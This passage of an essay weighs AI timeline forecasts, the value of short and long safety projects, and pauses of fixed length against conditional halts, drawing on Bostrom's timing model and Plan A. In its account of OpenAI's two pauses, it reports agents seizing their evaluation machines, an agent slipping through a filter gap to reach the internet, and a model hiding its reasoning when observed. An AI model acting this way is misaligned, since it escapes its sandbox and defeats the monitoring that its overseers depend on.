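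A planner can't settle this dispute, and the forecasts may well move again. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later in December 2025, and Kokotajlo and colleagues began moving them earlier again three months after that. A funder who rewrote the budget with each revision would have slowed down once and sped up three times within a year. The forum post *enough about ai timelines we already know what we need to* criticizes people who change strategy with every new model, and recommends work that is useful on any timeline.

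In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it assumes people have longer than 2027, or if it assumes everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback if it doesn't. Mowshowitz would be surprised but not shocked if AI still hadn't nearly taken over AI research by the end of 2028, and so tells readers to be ready for both upheaval in 2027 and a mostly normal 2029.

Someone who spends all their savings, drops out of a degree and exhausts their staff to be ready by next December fails the second half of this test, as does someone who stakes their reputation on 2027. Mowshowitz and Ord both expect that if 2027 passes uneventfully, critics will unfairly call the people who warned about it discredited. Ord therefore advises people to avoid statements that would discredit them if the deadline turns out to be late.

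The first half is harder to pass. Mowshowitz has not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody builds it in 2027. For now, a plan for that year can at most improve poor odds or help gain time.

### A one-year project and a six-year project

A worked example can show how much the choice of forecast matters. A funder can pay for six researcher-years of work, either as six people on a one-year project or as one person on a six-year project. If finished before the deadline, the one-year project is worth 1 and the six-year project is worth 2. Either is worth nothing if the deadline comes first.

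The short distribution gives a 50% chance that the deadline comes within one year and an 85% chance that it comes within six. The 50% is the middle of Lifland and colleagues' range, and the 85% is invented. The broad distribution gives 3% and 25%, which roughly fit Ord's forecast. A one-year project therefore has a 50% chance of finishing in time on the short distribution and a 97% chance on the broad one. For a six-year project, the chances are 15% and 75%.

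| | Short distribution | Broad distribution | Both equally likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year project | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Six-year project | 0.30 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Six-year project, if unfinished work keeps some value | 0.48 | 1.61 | 1.04 |

Under the short distribution, the six-year project is the better choice only if it is worth more than 3.3 times as much as the one-year project. Under the broad distribution, that threshold falls to 1.3. For a funder who can't decide between the two forecasts, it is about 1.6, well below the average of the other two, because most of the cases in which either project finishes in time come from the broad distribution.

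*Short Timelines don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, by Nesov, argues that people could hand an unfinished line of research to AI systems, which might otherwise never have explored it. To allow for this, the last row of the table assumes that the six-year project keeps a quarter of its value if the deadline comes after the first year but before the sixth. On the short distribution, that brings its value close to that of the one-year project. The handoff works only if AI systems that people can trust with the research arrive before the first one that people can't correct.

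Leverage can reverse the result. Suppose the field will have done so little by any deadline within the next six years that work ready in time counts three times as much. With both forecasts equally likely, the one-year project is now worth 1.31 and the six-year project still 0.90. If unfinished work also keeps a quarter of its value, and that quarter is tripled for an early deadline too, the six-year project rises to 1.33, practically equal to the one-year project.

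When the totals are this close, what the available people can do matters more than the forecast. An engineer who could secure a company's models by next winter should probably do that even if Ord is right about the dates. Someone with an idea for a six-year project worth five times as much as the one-year project could reasonably start it even on the short distribution, where the simple calculation gives the six-year project 0.75 and the one-year project 0.50. Ord recommends that people specialise in this way, with some preparing for an early deadline and others for a late one.

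## Can the deadline be moved until a solution is found?

Slower AI development would delay the deadline, and if safety research continued meanwhile, researchers would have a better chance of finding a solution in time.

### Fixed pauses and conditional halts

A pause of fixed length ends whether or not anyone has solved the control problem. In March 2023, for example, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Whoever chooses the length of a pause needs at least a rough idea of how long safety researchers will take.

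A conditional halt lasts until a requirement is met, so nobody has to estimate beforehand how long a solution will take. The same institute's Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. It didn't specify how many years the ban should last. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would hold superintelligence back until people can develop it safely, which might take decades.

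The solution time still matters under a conditional halt, because the halt has to last until a solution is found. Take the earlier example of a field that stays at 1,000 people and has completed 5,000 of a possible 1,000,000 researcher-years, and suppose the first uncorrectable system appears as soon as the restrictions end. A fixed pause of 20 years gives a 30% chance of a solution in time. A conditional halt with a 5% chance of collapsing each year, which would last 20 years on average, gives a 25% chance. If the yearly chance of collapse is 1%, the chance of a solution in time rises to 49%.

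Somebody also has to decide when the condition for ending the halt is met, and even broad scientific agreement could be mistaken. If the control problem has no solution, a conditional halt should never end, while a fixed pause would end anyway.

### How long Bostrom would wait

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates how long people should wait before developing superintelligence if they want to maximise the expected remaining years of life of everyone now alive. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. A better surgeon may become available later, but the patient may die first.

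The simplest version compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If the launch goes well, new medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%

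If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Waiting becomes attractive once safety research can lower the risk. Suppose the risk falls by the same proportion every year. People should then wait until it reaches this level:

risk at launch = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + k)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and k measures how fast the risk falls. If the risk falls by 10% a year, k is about 0.105 and the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 19%. The risk takes eight months to fall to that level from 20%, and more than nine years from 50%. The table gives some of the waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

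| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are longest when the starting risk is high and progress is fairly slow. If progress is very fast, the risk is soon low enough to stop waiting, and if there is almost no progress, waiting achieves little.

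Small changes to the assumptions reverse some of these results. With a 50% risk and no safety progress, the best choice is to launch immediately. If people also value each future year of life 3% less than the year before, the best choice is never to launch. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best choice is again to launch immediately.

The death rate matters too. A constant 2.5% a year gives the right average lifespan, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. Most people now alive will die decades from now, so the model makes a short wait look much more costly than it is. Putting 0.8% into the formula changes the wait from eight months to about 11 years when the starting risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year. (That goes somewhat too far the other way, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they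 get older.)

### Why Bostrom would pause late

A more complex version of the model lets the rate of safety progress change over time. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once it exists but isn't yet widely deployed, they can test the real system and use it to help with the research, so Bostrom expects a burst of progress followed by diminishing returns. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years and ends when the rate drops to 5%, with the risk still at about 26%.

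Bostrom summarizes this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning moving quickly to AGI, then being ready to pause before full deployment. In some scenarios, it is even worth speeding up the earlier stage to reach the burst of progress sooner.

Another version replaces the fixed delay with a rule that depends on safety tests, a kind of conditional halt. The tests are weak, since a system with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe passes nine times out of ten. Even so, people following the best rule would wait about 1.4 years on average if the true starting risk were 1%, and 8.9 years if it were 99%. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait by a year and a half and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%, but in another it shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk. Bostrom notes that tests help only if the people in charge are willing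 to act on the results.

Every version with a late pause also depends on people being able to restrain the finished system while they study it. If they already can't correct it, the deadline has passed and pausing won't help. They would have to stop just before the point where they can no longer correct the system, and nobody knows where that point is.

### Whose lives count

Many readers objected to counting only the lives of people now alive. On that assumption, the loss of all future generations doesn't matter, and a large chance of human extinction can be worth accepting for a chance at very long lives. People now alive may also care about their grandchildren, or about whether humanity survives. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the paper's support for faster AI development abhorrent in present circumstances.

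Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend this moral view as correct overall. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated view, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies. The paper leaves future generations for later work, and Bostrom cites his 2003 essay, in which he argued that very long delays can be best if they lower the risk of extinction. This is a fair defence of the exercise, but it means the waiting times above can't be used as advice without the rest of the moral view.

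The earlier *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) gives an idea of how much difference this makes. In this model, waiting another year for superintelligence is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than the chance that something else destroys civilisation that year. If that second chance is 0.1% a year (an invented figure), and the risk from superintelligence starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is about 29 years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's simple model. Binder was still surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a reasonable gamble.

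### Ten more years: Plan A

The most detailed plan for gaining time is Plan A, a scenario the AI Futures Project released in July 2026. The project's announcement, *AI 2040*, describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The agreement lets each side verify that the other is complying, and it sets up a regulatory system that the two countries run together. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls this system the plan's linchpin.

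The slowdown gives safety researchers what *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* calls "a cautious decade" to solve alignment, while governments spread the technology's power more widely and keep the process reversible. Life still changes very fast, and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. The date in the story is 2040, but according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with Kokotajlo, the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment was still unsolved.

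How much an extra decade helps depends on how fast the field grows. In the log-uniform model, a field that stays at 1,000 people has an 11% chance of finding a solution in the next 4 years and a 25% chance in the next 14. If the field doubles every two years, those chances are 19% and 81%, although it would have to grow to 128,000 people by the end of the 14 years. A pause would therefore help much less if nobody hired more safety researchers during it.

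Some people who broadly support the project want a longer delay. Plan S, a scenario published with Plan A, aims for more than 25 years, and a member of the team conceded that it might be the better plan. A participant in the discussion who had worked on the project proposed severe limits on computing power instead, and guessed that these could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

Another participant thought a longer delay should be used to make people more intelligent, so that they could solve alignment or find better options. The team member replied that substantially raising the whole world's intelligence within 30 years was almost impossible, and that if only a few people became more intelligent, they might build superintelligence faster. But if alignment is far beyond present researchers, ten more years of the same work may not be enough.

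### Christiano's case for slowing down now

Christiano, whose forecast of a possible takeover within three years is among the more alarming, argues that people should probably slow down now so that they can slow down later. He wants companies and governments to use the time to improve security, governance and their ability to judge risks. He also proposes more transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination.

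His reason is that the late pause Bostrom prefers may be impossible to maintain. Christiano thinks that if a company built a very powerful system and then delayed using it, "there is a good chance those systems would leak or be stolen" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). The company would then have lost its lead and would face a competitor, perhaps a less cautious one, with the same system. He also doubts that companies' risk assessments are good enough to show when development is going wrong.

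Mowshowitz summarises the proposal as a pause on improving AI algorithms until security and alignment are ready. This condition is less demanding than a complete solution, since companies would need only enough security to keep their models from being stolen and enough understanding to know when to stop again. It is easier to check whether a company can withstand a determined attack than whether it has solved alignment, so people might agree more readily on when to end the pause.

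Bostrom warns that an early pause may look pointless afterwards and make people less willing to stop when it matters. But if people use the early pause to prepare for a later one, it will have a visible result. Christiano's case also becomes stronger as the deadline approaches, since security can take years to build.

### OpenAI's two pauses

Pauses so far have been very short. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training models by rewarding good results) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. AI agents that the company was testing had earlier taken over the computers running their evaluation, in an incident involving the company Hugging Face. There was also early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, had crossed OpenAI's "critical" threshold for hacking ability.

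OpenAI used the two weeks to attack its own research systems in search of weaknesses and to extend its monitoring. The new monitoring requires roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it covers. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. After the two weeks, the largest planned training run was still on hold until smaller runs had produced more evidence of alignment, and many tests of Astra were still on hold until security was stronger.

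The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. (Its chief executive called for an industry-wide slowdown the next month.)

Astra came out soon afterwards. According to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026), the model recognized about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. In Bostrom's terms, people had run the tests but didn't base the decision on the results.

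The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that an agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. Its search tool returned nothing useful, so it tried other search engines and eventually found a gap in the system's filters that let it reach a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training, evaluating and using tools with its most capable models until it had closed the gap and tested the system further. It also abandoned training on the model involved.

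Work resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, with the models cut off from the live internet, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). This pause was also conditional, but the condition was to repair a security system, which is why it could end so quickly.

Together, the two pauses lasted 25 days. Bostrom's 1.3-year pause would be about 19 times as long, and Plan A's delay almost 150 times. If the 25 days had moved the whole world's deadline, 1,000 safety researchers would have gained about 68 researcher-years. If the total would otherwise have been 10,000 researcher-years, the extra 68 would have raised the chance of a solution by about 0.1 percentage points. The real delay was smaller because other companies carried on. The pauses may still have been worthwhile for the security flaws fixed during them, but they added hardly any time for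 solving the control problem.

### If rivals don't stop

While a company waits, its competitors may release a better model and win over its customers, investors and researchers. In 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety rules that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Bostrom thinks a leading company could safely use up its lead on extra precautions, but the lead is only months long and nobody is sure who has it.

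The usual answer is to have everyone slow down together. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki hopes the industry will do this. OpenAI has promised to argue for international rules on when development should slow or stop. Anthropic co-founder Clark says about 1,337 employees of the leading Western AI companies have also asked the US government to help pace AI progress.

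An agreement between governments has its own problems. MIRI concedes that its proposed treaty would give up America's lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets, and that inspections could leak sensitive information. Bostrom adds that some countries may cheat or refuse to join, and that a national ban with a military exception could move the work into secret projects. A very strict global system might never allow superintelligence, or might lead towards totalitarianism. He sees more promise in a limited deal, such as the United States and China both stopping large training runs for a set time while inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

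Competition is therefore a strong argument against one company stopping alone for several years. It is a weaker argument against a verifiable agreement by both sides to stop, though nobody has yet shown that they can reach one.

### If computing power builds up

A pause on training doesn't necessarily stop chips from improving. If the available computing power grew by 40% a year during a ten-year pause, it would be 29 times greater at the end. Companies might then make a much larger jump than if they had continued steadily, and what researchers had learned from older models might not apply to the new ones. Bostrom warns that in the worst case, the pause could last until people can run dangerous models on ordinary computers.

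Plan A deals with this by letting computing power grow and be used under supervision, while holding back better algorithms. Most of the remaining progress then comes from hardware, which governments can see. The alternative is to restrict chips and let algorithms improve more slowly. Under either approach, a much more efficient algorithm could still make the existing computing power far more dangerous.

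One critic of Plan A thinks such a discovery is likely, and wants to stop researchers from sharing advances in AI at all. The team member answered that this would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant worried that the American and Chinese governments would both know the secret algorithm and could run it without telling each other. Others think most improvements in algorithms depend on large amounts of computing power, so controlling the data centres would slow both kinds of progress. This seems to be the most important technical disagreement about how long a halt could last.

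### If safety research needs stronger models

In Bostrom's example, the first 0.3 years with an AGI system reduce the risk as much as seven years of earlier work, which reduces it by 5% a year. If this is right, a long pause before AGI would keep researchers away from the systems they can learn the most from.

But researchers are far from finished studying the models they already have, and the experiments with automated alignment researchers suggest that existing models can do useful work. A pause on building stronger models wouldn't stop this work, and OpenAI moved safety research to its newly secured systems first. A slowdown like Plan A would still give researchers stronger models over time, with longer to study each one. The objection is a good reason to save some time for a late pause, but it doesn't support going as fast as possible, because rapid progress could shorten the stage when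 a system is strong enough for researchers to learn a lot from but still weak enough to correct.

### If the benefits come later

About 170,000 people die each day, so a ten-year delay would mean about 620 million deaths, or nearly 8% of everyone now alive. If superintelligence could prevent all of those deaths, and we count only lives, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of superintelligence killing everyone by more than about 8 percentage points. Cutting that risk from 50% to 40% would therefore justify the delay, but eliminating a 5% risk would not.

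The actual harm from waiting is probably smaller, since new medicines need trials and take time to reach people even after they're invented. Rodriguez points out that people could keep using today's models, which could already transform science and medicine. Kokotajlo, who denies that his group opposes economic growth, told Semafor that people have to avoid the risks to benefit from the abundance. That is true, but it leaves open how long they should wait. Anyone who also counts future generations would accept a ten-year delay for a much smaller reduction in risk.
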